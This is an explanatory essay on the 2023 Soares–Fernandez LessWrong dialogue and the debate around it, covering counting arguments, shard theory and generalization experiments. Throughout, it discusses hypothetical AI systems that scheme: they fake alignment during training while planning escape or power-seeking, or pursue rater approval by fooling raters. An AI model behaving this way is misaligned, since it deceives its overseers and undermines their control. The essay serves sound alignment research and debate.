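# The Soares–Fernandez dialogue of December 2023 on what minds machine learning will find

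## The 2023 dispute that led to the conversation

In December 2023, a lightly edited chat log between Nate Soares and Ronny Fernandez appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, under a title that begins *Ronny and Nate discuss what sorts of minds*. They discussed whether a powerful AI produced by today's training methods would care about the things people care about. Neither man expected an AI to acquire good values by accident. But Fernandez had moved somewhat toward the views of Quintin Pope, a much more hopeful researcher, after talking to him, and in the chat he tried to explain Pope's reasons to Soares.

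Soares was a senior figure at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He was used to arguing in public, and in early 2022 he was among those who offered to take readers' questions on *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, published exchanges between MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and other researchers. In a 2022 essay, Soares wrote that he despaired about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, mainly because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. He called it "flatly false" that he thought the problem was extraordinarily hard on a technical level, and compared it to mastering any other scientific field.

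Fernandez has less of a public record. In a comment on LessWrong, he describes himself as "just some guy" who has been around for a while. He found the site in 2009, got a lot of downvotes, took the advice to read its founding essays closely, and absorbed many of the site's habits of thought. He has taught informal classes on Bayesian reasoning (how to revise a probability when evidence comes in) and written notices explaining why the site is featuring a given post. So he came from the same intellectual culture as Soares, which probably mattered for the job he was about to do.

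### What training does and does not select

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its behavior depends on a set of adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts with the weights at more or less random values. The network receives an example, say the first half of a sentence, and outputs a guess at the next word. A formula called the loss, L, measures how bad the guess was. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope of the loss: how much L would rise or fall if w changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step downhill,

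w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The language models of 2023 went through a long first stage of predicting human text, and then a shorter one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rated answers and training made the well-rated kind more likely.

The loss scores the network's outputs and has no term for what the network is trying to achieve, if anything. As long as the raters judge correctly, an assistant that cares about the user and one that cares only about the thumbs-up give the same answers and earn the same scores, so the slope of the loss can't distinguish them. They behave differently only when a rater can be fooled, or after training ends.

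Mikhail Samin (2023) took this further in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. He argued that if a system has a goal unrelated to people but understands that scoring well now will serve that goal later, it will score well, and gradient descent will keep improving its skill without changing its goal. This is an argument that such a system could survive training. How likely training is to produce one depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Most of the 2023 dispute came from differing beliefs about that bias.

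### The space of possible minds

The older intuition on the pessimists' side came from a picture that Yudkowsky drew in 2008. In it, all human minds occupy a tiny dot, because a sexually reproducing species cannot vary much. Three successively larger regions surround the dot: minds that people would still recognize as persons, everything such minds might grow into, and minds in general. Yudkowsky wrote that any two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia. He also calculated that there are about two to the power of a trillion minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim that all minds do X has that many chances to be false, and a claim that some mind does X has that many chances to be true.

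This point concerns which minds could exist, not how likely a given engineering process is to produce each of them. If a process can only produce a narrow range of minds, the other possible minds are irrelevant. Yudkowsky drew a modest conclusion, that we should avoid generalizing over all minds and look at what follows from a particular mind's makeup. A forecast requires a further step, the counting argument, which holds that very many different minds would do well in training and that few of them share human values.

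Soares had supplied part of that step in his 2022 essay. He argued that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so capable systems converge on similar ways of thinking. But what a system aims at is a "free parameter", and he saw no comparable pull toward human aims. His main example was evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, and it did so by giving them hunger and sexual pleasure. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they kept eating and having sex for pleasure rather than for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms.

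He also told a story about a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, accepts shutdown and answers moral questions well, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy after all. Then its abilities begin to work far outside anything it trained on (Soares called this a "sharp left turn"), but its good behavior does not carry over. On this view, the good behavior of present models is weak evidence about later ones. Soares admitted that this was inconvenient, because people who doubted him now would probably keep doubting until it was too late. His view also made a dispute with the optimists more or less certain, since most of their evidence came from present models.

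Soares has kept the underlying idea. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he later wrote with Yudkowsky, compares a good outcome to a prophecy that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. On this view, an outcome that specific won't happen unless the dominant forces in the world are steering toward it. Pope in effect answered that training steers toward the good outcome.

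### Pope's objections and shard theory

Yudkowsky said on the Bankless podcast in early 2023 that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. In March, Pope published a long reply that went through the interview claim by claim and estimated the chance of doom at around 5%.

In the interview Yudkowsky had described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope thought the image badly misleading. Real data in many dimensions almost never fill the space, but cluster on thin strands with vast gaps between them. For example, nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is static, not a photograph. The minds that people could build soon depend on a learning process and on data. Few learning processes work well, and researchers who sought only good performance on language had arrived at something much like the brain's process, which is a great deal of prediction plus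 a little reinforcement. The data are mostly human writing. So the reachable minds should be few, and closer to ours than the sphere suggests.

As evidence, he cited experiments in which researchers stitched together parts of separately trained networks, and one in which they trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million. He granted that ordinary training is much less restricted. Both results are evidence against the idea that networks can turn out in any way at all. But they concern how networks represent the world, and an image classifier has no aims to compare with anyone's. Soares had already conceded that there are limits on how minds represent the world.

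Pope's objection to the evolution analogy bears more directly on the disagreement. Pope argued that evolution could not edit a human's values directly. It could only shape the learning process and reward circuits through which each person learned values during life. Ancestral humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not attach a motive to it. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes a network's values and thinking directly, and an AI that has read human text will already have a concept of human values during training. Pope had an ordinary explanation for ice cream, Yudkowsky's favorite example of a drive gone astray. People have circuits that reward sugar and fat, so eating ice cream triggers those circuits and makes them more inclined to seek it out. Pope's lesson for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

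He did not call this easy, because the reward often comes from a learned model whose exact shape its makers don't know. That reservation matters because a rater who has been fooled rewards a bad action without noticing, which is when the two imaginary assistants differ.

These replies drew on shard theory, a view Pope had developed with Alex Turner. It describes values as many separate influences on decisions, each formed by past reinforcement and active in certain contexts. Yudkowsky's readers had learned to think of values as something like a utility function, a single score that a mind tries to maximize everywhere. In shard theory, the pull toward the ice cream shop is one shard, and a parent's concern for a crying child would be another. If AI values form this way, they depend largely on what developers reinforce and in which situations.

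It also follows that some goals are much easier to instill than others. Yudkowsky often posed the task of making an AI that copies a strawberry down to the cellular level and does nothing else of consequence. Pope replied that nobody could raise a human whose values revolved around copying one strawberry, and that training instills tendencies that have plenty of examples. There are almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but many of people acting on human values. If he was right, the "free parameter" is not free, because the training data influence it.

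### “AI is easy to control”

In September 2023, Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, made a related case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). The essay opposed a moratorium on AI research and introduced what she called the white box argument for optimism about alignment. Some readers objected that training might only teach an AI to play a nicer character without making it internalize the goal. Belrose answered that to internalize a goal means roughly to keep pursuing it in new situations. This definition turns an unclear question about inner motives into one about how networks generalize, which people can study. Soares could accept the definition and still say that nobody can study in advance the situation he feared, in which an AI has a real chance to take over.

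Around the end of November, Belrose and Pope launched a website called AI Optimists with an essay, “AI is easy to control”, that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The essay centered on the white box argument. Parents and teachers shape children from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and cannot see or edit their synapses, yet most children absorb the values of their culture fairly well. Developers can read every weight in a network and calculate which changes would produce the behavior they want, so they ought to do better than parents. They can also reset the system's memory and run the same test thousands of times.

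The essay also argued that gradient descent would remove hidden plots. If an AI were secretly planning murder, the circuitry holding the plan would not improve its score, so gradient descent would dismantle it and reuse the parts. The essay also argued that morality can't be very complicated, because children learn it within a few years. An AI would therefore learn it before becoming dangerous, and would then want help staying moral. The essay added that each controllable generation of AI could help control the next.

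Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, doubted the essay's comparison with children. He thought most people turn out kind largely because evolution gave them social drives that nobody yet knows how to write down, and only in small part because of their parents. He also noted that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of unrelated thoughts, without the brain overwriting it, and guessed that the brain edits desires with a cruder method than gradient descent. This objection leaves the essay's argument about plots intact for systems trained like the language models of 2023, and Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to disown the essay if the most powerful AI turned out to work differently. Belrose refused, replying that any white-box optimization method would suffice, whether or not the system resembled a language model.

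Samin's objection to the same argument is harder to answer, because it accepts gradient descent as it is. The essay assumes that scheming contributes nothing to a system's score. If a system scores well *because* it is scheming, its planning ability earns the score, and training would strengthen that ability.

### Soares's quick takes and the invitation

Soares (2023) responded briefly in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* after a friend asked what he thought of the essay, which he said he had only skimmed. He wrote that having a network's weights is a long way from understanding them, and that research into a network's insides would probably show people how to build more capable systems before it showed them how to align any. He found AIs' present good behavior no more reassuring than a squirrel's failure to invent birth control. He also thought the essay confused an AI's ability to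 work out what humans want, which nobody disputed, with caring about it.

His best illustration of that gap was a machine trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. The machine might copy von Neumann's thinking perfectly, then use it to notice that it is not human, that strange beings are trying to use it for their own ends, and that it should find out what it wants before helping them. The same habits of thought lead to different behavior when the motives are different. Overall, he was "unimpressed" by the essay.

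Pope, who said he had only skimmed the reply, was annoyed. He said the white box argument was about how much better one can steer a system when the optimizer has access to the weights, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works. It had almost nothing to do with understanding a network's insides. The essay had also claimed more than that AI would *know* human values. It argued that values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so an AI would be aligned before it was capable enough to destroy civilization. Pope was right that Soares had missed both points. Soares had answered a more familiar argument, and to support his objection about caring, he still needed to explain why an AI would not come to care about values that are so easy to learn.

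In the comments, a reader called the mutual contempt between the two sides embarrassing for the field and said that hundreds of people's career decisions depended on these arguments. The reader asked for a dialogue between someone with Soares's beliefs and someone with Belrose's, and Belrose offered to have one with Soares.

The conversation published on LessWrong later that month was less direct. According to its opening note, someone had suggested that Fernandez might understand the Pope and Belrose camp's argument and be able to explain it to Soares, and Soares invited him to chat. Fernandez later said he had thought the topic was his own change of mind after talking to Pope, not the essay.

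## The argument from the number of possible minds

Fernandez told Soares that he used to put the chances of alignment by default at about 2^-10000 to 1. Alignment by default means a trained system turns out to have good values even though nobody tried to give it any. He still thought he could defend a figure like that for a search over Python programs, but he had become much less sure about it for trained neural networks.

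### Ten thousand bits

Soares later explained in the comments that he had understood the number in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. If a full specification of human values took 10,000 bits, it would fit in 1,250 characters of plain text, less than a page. If a program were written by flipping a coin for every bit, the part that fixes its goals would specify human values only if all 10,000 flips landed the right way, which has a probability of (1/2)^10000, or about 1 in 10^3010.

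The figure of 10,000 bits is a guess, since nobody knows how to measure the description length of human values. The conclusion hardly depends on it, because at 1,000 bits the chance would still be about 1 in 10^301. But the conclusion does depend on the search being blind. When coin flips generate the programs, a program's chance of appearing depends only on its length, with shorter programs more likely. This is why Fernandez could accept the figure for Python and doubt it for networks. Gradient descent on human writing is a very different search, and for all he knew, human values might take very few extra bits there.

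### What the training data already supply

Soares thought the 10,000-bit figure answered the wrong question. One should start from the training observations, he wrote, not from Python's standard library, and count the further bits needed to pin down human values. If K(V) is the number of bits needed to specify values V from scratch, and K(V | D) is the number still needed by someone who already has the data D, then the chance in this model is

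2^−K(V | D), not 2^−K(V).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the data supply 9,900 of the 10,000 bits. That leaves 100, and the chance is about 1 in 10^30, which is still hopeless but 2^9900 times better than before. If the data supply 9,995 bits, five remain and the chance is 1 in 32. The argument therefore depends on how many bits remain, and a person can go from expecting near-certain doom to being mildly worried by changing their mind about what human text contains.

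This correction favors the optimists, since human text contains a lot about human values. But data that describe human values don't necessarily make a system pursue them, and the same data describe other possible goals, such as getting people to press the thumbs-up button. Suppose it takes 100 further bits to pick out human values from the data and 80 to pick out the thumbs-up goal. Under this model, the thumbs-up goal is then 2^20 (about a million) times as likely, however thoroughly the data cover human ethics.

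Soares guessed that at least 100 bits would remain for trained networks. He said he could see enough ways of performing well that there might be at least 33 "knobs" with at least 10 settings each, all of which would have to be right for an AI to do something valuable with the stars. That gives 10^33 combinations, or about 2^110. The multiplication assumes that the knobs are independent and that each setting is equally likely. If training had a 90% chance of setting each knob correctly, independently of the others, all 33 would be right about 3% of the time. If getting one knob right guaranteed the rest, the chance of getting all 33 right would be the same as for that one knob. Soares acknowledged that the knobs might be correlated.

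He also meant alignment by default in its strongest sense, in which one takes any model that performs well on some task and hopes it is aligned. That could work if the roughly human way of doing the task were almost the only way, but he thought it was not, because of the knobs.

### Whether the odds were probabilities

One commenter found all this "straightforwardly insane". If Fernandez had moved from 2^-10000 to a probability he could take seriously, the commenter argued, he had been wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude, which should essentially never happen to anyone who reasons with probabilities. The commenter would have expected him to distrust whatever produced the first number, but he instead made another claim of the same form about Python programs. The commenter saw a milder version of this fault in people who put the chance of AI doom above 90%.

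Part of the confusion came from a typo. Soares had written in the chat that he could get "more than 100:1" against alignment by default, and then that the odds were probably more extreme than 2^-100 to 1. He explained that he had meant the second figure.

Soares also said that his betting odds were nowhere near 2^-100, and he doubted that Fernandez's had ever been near 2^-10000. He said that any human attempt at alignment would change the situation completely, and that his chance of being wrong about the biases of gradient descent was itself far greater than 2^-100. He gave Fernandez's figure as an example of such an error, because it left out the training data. He had been trying to find out whether they disagreed about how the number of ways a program can turn out, weighted by length, compares with the number of ways a network can turn out, weighted by how easily gradient descent reaches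 them.

Another commenter described the figure as the probability inside a model, before allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. That chance dominates the final estimate. Someone who gives the coin-flip model a 1% chance of being wrong, and alignment a 10% chance in that case, should put alignment at 1 in 1,000 or higher. The critic replied that he would have sympathized if Fernandez had called the number a half-baked heuristic. He objected to people calling such heuristics "models" and then giving them far more weight in decisions than they deserve.

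I think the critic was wrong about what the two men believed but right about how much weight the calculation deserves. Once Soares had listed the ways it could mislead, the calculation supported only the weaker claim that a good outcome needs an explanation, not any particular probability of a bad one. Training might provide that explanation.

### From a sense of many ways to an argument

The last part of the chat was about whether the argument could be formalized. One speaker, apparently Soares, described the basic argument as "there's really a lot of ways for a model to do well in training". The speaker did not know how to formalize this, and asked what made the formal version for Python programs convincing.

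For Python programs, a rule that counts a program half as much for each extra bit of length turns "a lot of ways" into a probability. For a network with billions of weights, the relevant probability is how often training ends at each setting of those weights. To formalize the argument, someone would have to say how likely training is to produce each kind of mind, which was the original question.

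A reader raised the more damaging objection that the same reasoning would have ruled out GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, because more hacks achieve a low loss than achieve a low loss and are also useful to people. GPT-3 exists, so either this kind of counting is a poor guide to what training produces, or anyone who relies on it has to explain why it fails for language but works for values.

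### Belrose and Pope's parody

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope developed this objection at length in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their target, narrower than the argument in the chat, was the claim that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that pretend to be aligned while planning to escape or gain power. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a long report on scheming, had set out the argument that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well in training, while an AI that behaves well for honest reasons needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

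Belrose and Pope parodied this argument by applying it to overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. In the parody, more networks overfit than generalize, because a network that generalizes has to compute something specific on new inputs, while one that overfits can do anything there. So, other things equal, we should expect a network that overfits.

Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign a sum to every pair. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all of them right. The network generalized, even though the share of those functions that do even moderately well on new problems is too small for standard software to compute.

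Real networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues had deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on unseen data. Ordinary training misses these bad networks, even though they were often close to the good ones it finds.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favor any. The rule's answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A later essay on LessWrong, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick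 a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. All three methods treat something as uniformly random, so the word "random" doesn't settle which one to use.

Belrose and Pope's second objection was to the idea that an AI's goals can be counted at all. The counting argument seems to depend on an AI having a "goal slot", whose contents can be swapped while the planning machinery stays the same. They thought training would rarely produce this design, because a general planner that can serve any goal has to keep a lot of information that is useless for its present task. They also thought that a system's explicit objective might be a poor guide to what the system does. Suppose a hospital planner asks a language model for many plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and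 picks the one with the lowest score. They expected that, with enough plans to choose from, the planner would end up telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than hacking its own server or blackmailing the administration to keep the score down.

They concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody alone can't justify an estimate that low. Showing that an argument for scheming is unsound removes a reason to expect scheming, but a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers. They briefly gave some, such as a bias in networks toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, and left the detail for a later essay.

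### Counting networks instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose earlier talk had used a counting argument, answered that they should have counted settings of a network's weights rather than functions. Many different settings compute the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones, so the parody fails if we count settings.

Another commenter gave a version with computer files. Suppose a network is a one-megabyte program. If it stores its training data in a table that takes up half the space, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are about 2^4,000,000 such programs. A program that uses a simple rule might need only, say, a kilobyte, which leaves nearly 8 million bits free. The number of such programs is then 2 to the power of nearly 8 million, so they vastly outnumber the programs that store their data. This count implies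 that networks should generalize.

Steven Byrnes applied the same idea to goals in a comment on the essay. He called the counting argument and the simplicity argument "two sides of the same coin". A list of possible goals that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Likewise, "the goal is" is a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness", and if the instruction stops after "is", the random bits that follow fill in the goal. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal, so training can't rule out the odd goals the way it rules out wrong sums.

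This is the strongest reply, and it explains why networks can generalize well at addition and still end up with the wrong aims. But it applies only if the AI can already scheme. Byrnes agreed that the counting argument gives negligible evidence for doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. He also granted that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts somewhat against deception.

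Belrose was not persuaded. She said that counting functions at least makes it clear why someone would think there are more schemers. But nobody had shown that more settings of the weights correspond to scheming than to honest good behavior, which she called an empirical claim that could easily be false. She also thought that an argument using the real distribution of starting weights would no longer be a counting argument. A participant in the later discussion made a similar point with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Counting possibilities is of little use when some are much more probable than others.

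Soares had already proposed weighting networks by how easily gradient descent reaches them, so the parody does not refute his version of the argument. Belrose's answer to Hubinger does apply to that version, because Soares had no way to calculate the weights, though he had a strong sense that many bad outcomes were within reach.

The 2026 essay took a position between the two camps. Its author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but thought this evidence weakens as the thing counted gets further from how developers train systems. A commenter objected that under almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities, friendly minds are a tiny share. The author replied that of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any produce an animal with legs, yet evolution makes legs all the time. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection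 process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution produces legs.

The commenter's illustrative figures show a shift close to the one Fernandez had described. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at something like 1 in 10^9999, rising to about 20% after training on human data and perhaps 50% after further training. As he said, almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the distribution.

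### Training many models and comparing them

A reader of the chat had suggested doing some of that work by training a set of different models and checking whether they generalize alike. If they generalize in radically different ways, there are many ways to do well in training, and if they generalize similarly, there are few.

Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had run such a test in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They further trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test questions, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers then asked questions that a model could not answer by matching words, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer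 visited the doctor. On these, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

So copies with equal scores differed greatly, even though they had started from the same pretrained model. This supports Soares's suspicion that there are many ways to do well. But BERT is small by current standards, and the copies differed in how they processed sentences, which is very different from having different goals.

Modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock, gives a more hopeful result. Zack Davis uses it in a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). Researchers trained a small network on some of the possible addition problems, and it learned to place the numbers around a circle and find the answer by trigonometry. A slightly different network also used a circle, but took the midpoint between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoints of 2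 and 4, of 1 and 5, and of 7 and 11 all fall on the line from 3 to 9, and each pair adds to 6. When two numbers sit opposite each other, the midpoint is the center, where all the lines cross, so the network learned a second circle to tell those cases apart.

The two networks worked differently inside, but both gave correct answers to problems they had not seen. The optimists take this to show that data can determine the intended behavior even when a naive count of functions makes that look impossible. Davis's pessimist objects that addition, unlike goodness, has one consistent solution. That seems right to me, but it is a claim about goodness, and counting functions cannot establish it.

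A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay raised a case that falls between these results. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. The system then learned the intended rule, even though an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted those games. The researchers could fix the fault because they knew what had gone wrong and could add the missing situation to the training.

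That is harder when the situation cannot appear in training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argued, using mathematical examples and experiments, that language models with equivalent test loss can behave very differently. This is because the loss is an average over text that actually occurs. A prompt with probability zero adds nothing to that average, so two models can predict text equally well and respond to the prompt in completely different ways. An AI's first real chance to take over would be close to such a prompt, and comparing the two models' losses beforehand would not tell them apart.

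## Whether training leads to humanlike values

A mind can change the values that training gave it. People sometimes notice that two of their moral reactions conflict, and they give one up or find a principle that covers both. A capable AI could presumably do the same, so it might start with odd motives and reason its way to ones that people would endorse. Soares and Fernandez discussed this possibility after the counting argument, under a heading that describes reflection as path dependent. This means that the outcome depends on where reflection starts and on the order of its steps.

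### Where reflection ends

According to a line from the chat that a commenter quoted, most people with working brains have absorbed values and "reflective machinery" similar enough that "they converge to roughly the same place". A mind that starts with different values, or revises them differently, may end up somewhere else.

Soares had given an example of the second problem in a 2022 essay against shard theory. Hardly anyone could bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one after another, but people have dropped bombs that killed as many. Someone who notices this conflict might decide to care about distant victims as much as near ones, or might dismiss the horror of killing at close range as squeamishness. Which conclusion they reach from the same two reactions depends on how they settle conflicts.

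If reflection leads every mind to the same values, even a strange AI would eventually reach them. If the result depends on where a mind starts, people may agree with each other only because they start from similar places. We would expect humans to agree in either case, so their agreement can't show that an AI would agree with them.

The commenter who quoted that line doubted that people agree in detail. Someone who loves seafood and hates pizza wants a different menu from someone with the opposite tastes. But both can accept that people should get to eat what they find tasty, and the commenter suspected that most human preferences agree at a similar level of abstraction. This makes convergence among humans more believable, but gives little reason to expect it from AI. Both diners can accept the principle about food because each of them eats and cares somewhat about the other. An AI that cared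 only about its test scores would have no reason to adopt it.

### Flapping wings

The optimists could answer that an AI would not start from such a strange place. One interpretation of shard theorists in the chat is that the shards behind human values are "very proximal to minds", or close to what anything needs in order to think. A commenter objected that in shard theory the shards *are* the values, and nobody builds values around them. This correction doesn't undermine the argument that if every mind that learns well needs certain drives, an AI will have them too, and its reflection will begin near the human starting point.

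The reply in the chat was an analogy with flight: however much someone argues that any flying device has to flap its wings, "that won't constrain airplane designs". Engineers fixed the wing in place and used a propeller to push it through the air, though flapping would look like a requirement to someone who had seen only birds, bats and insects fly. Human drives may likewise be evolution's way of doing a job that a machine can do differently.

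A commenter parodied this analogy by applying it to minds, saying that however long people insist a machine must reflect in order to think, machine designs will not be bound by that requirement. The parody has a point, because thinking may have real requirements, just as airplanes need lift as much as birds do even though they don't flap. The analogy shows that a feature of every known example may be unnecessary, but it can't show which features are. Finding that out requires examining each drive to see whether it is more like lift, which flight requires, or flapping, which it doesn't.

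### Curiosity

Readers of the chat had this argument about curiosity. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things and receives a reward when it does well. If rewards are rare, it may never come across one. Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that demands a long series of correct moves before the player scores, defeated many early agents for this reason. Researchers made progress by also rewarding the agent for novelty,

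r = r_task + β · r_new,

where r_new is larger when the agent meets something unfamiliar or hard to predict, and β sets how much that counts.

One commenter expected developers to write a term for curiosity into the code of a powerful AI, because it would be essential for learning. Curiosity is useful only under some conditions. A plant can do little with what it might find out, and an animal benefits only if it lives long enough to use what it learns, in a world that is neither fully predictable nor hopelessly random. Developers train AI in worlds of that kind, so this human drive could well recur in AI.

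The commenter thought this was bad news, and was puzzled that parts of the chat seemed to treat a curious AI as a good thing. An AI that values novelty for its own sake may put novelty ahead of people. For example, it might care about the welfare of someone in a burning house but also be very curious about what people say and do when they are on fire. The commenter also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who pointed out that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Soares similarly argued in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

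Another commenter objected that a rescuer needs curiosity, since otherwise it might overlook a fire hose. The first replied that this concerned whether the rescue would succeed, not whether the AI would attempt it, and that an agent can explore without enjoying exploration. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, needed no built-in drive to protect its queen, because it could learn from experience that losing the queen usually loses the game. People read very boring books when they need the information in them. Developers could perhaps turn off a sufficiently capable AI's curiosity drive without making it less capable. A comment on *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a talk from December 2025, made the same argument about play and anger, adding that a competent AI could imitate them when useful.

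Curiosity therefore seems necessary early in training, as lift is for anything that flies, but dispensable later, as flapping is for planes. That is a problem for the hope that shared drives will produce shared values, because curiosity is one of the easiest drives to defend as common to all learners, and even it involves no concern for anyone. For the hope to hold, compassion or friendship would have to be just as useful to a learning machine, in a way that calculated cooperation couldn't replace.

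### Training an agent in a simulation

Developers can reward the behavior they want instead of waiting for the right drives to appear. The chat then turned to training an agent in a simulation. In one reader's rough summary, Fernandez's position was that alignment by default is very unlikely, but developers will use reinforcement learning and point the system at lots of things they want it to do. After talking to Pope, he sometimes thought this might reproduce human values accurately enough.

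Shard theory explains how that could work. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward center. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. In the same way, an agent rewarded for helping simulated people might acquire a tendency to help. A simulation would also let developers stage thousands of situations, including emergencies that they could not safely stage with real people.

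According to the same reader's summary, Soares answered that there are many ways to get anything done, so telling a system what you want probably won't make it value what you value. An agent might help people because it cares about them, because helping has always led to reward, or because it likes them to look pleased. These motives all earn the same reward until a situation arises where they lead to different actions. Fernandez agreed that this was a problem but said he had no strong argument for it.

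Turner had worked through a simpler case in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. At first the agent might learn to approach anything shiny, so the trainers would swap the diamond for other objects and penalize the agent for approaching them. They would do this early, before the agent could plan over many steps or knew it was in training, so that it could not fake the right preference.

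Soares replied that the agent would still pick up many related goals, such as liking glittering things, liking stones cut in a certain style, or wanting to be near diamonds rather than wanting diamonds to exist. Each swap removes a confusion that the trainers thought of. If 20 features usually accompany diamonds and the trainers separate 15 of them from diamonds, the agent's motives can still include any mixture of the other five.

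A shard theorist can accept some mixture of values, since an agent that values diamonds strongly and glitter weakly will still produce diamonds. Soares thought the plan would fail later, when the agent became smart and reflected on its mixed motives, so the proposal again faces the problem of path dependence. Training can influence an agent's starting values, and developers could also reward it for settling conflicts between them well. But they would be rewarding its answers, and an agent can give the right answers for many reasons.

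The chat also covered an "autogpt-ish" design, named after AutoGPT, a 2023 program that lets a language model plan and act in a loop. A commenter thought that if the model never thinks of killing humans, plans built from its thoughts are less likely to kill them. This design relies more on human text than on rewards. The reader who summarized the chat guessed that Pope's optimism really came from this, because a system that has to think in human concepts has fewer ways to get things done. Developers have since combined the two approaches by training models first on text and then with reinforcement learning on long tasks.

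### Many hurdles

Soares said in the chat that his high expectation of doom came from a sense that there were lots of hurdles and that "humanity will flub at least one (and probably lots)". His pessimism did not depend on any one of these problems being very hard, which was part of what he meant when he said alignment was not all that hard. The reader who wrote the summary had not known this about him and found it "disturbingly compelling".

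Suppose there are ten hurdles and humanity has a 90% chance of clearing each. If they are independent, the chance of clearing all ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

Ten fairly easy problems, each with a 90% chance of being solved, can leave the odds at about two to one against solving them all. Soares was more pessimistic, since those chances imply only one expected failure and he expected many. If each chance were 70%, the expected number of failures would be three and the chance of solving every problem would be about 3%.

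The chance of clearing every hurdle depends heavily on whether the hurdles are independent. The carefulness that gets a developer over one hurdle probably helps with the next. Suppose the developers are equally likely to be careful, and clear each hurdle 99% of the time, or careless, and clear each 81% of the time. The average for each hurdle is still 90%, but the chance of clearing all ten rises to about 51%. If success at one hurdle guaranteed success at the rest, that chance would be 90%. Dependence can also hurt, for example if effort spent on one problem leaves less for another.

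Second attempts matter even more. If developers could notice each failure and try again, with another independent 90% chance, they would clear each hurdle 99% of the time and all ten about 90% of the time. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes an argument that developers can expect such chances because progress has been "extremely smooth" and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. The article also describes experiments researchers use to try to find failures early.

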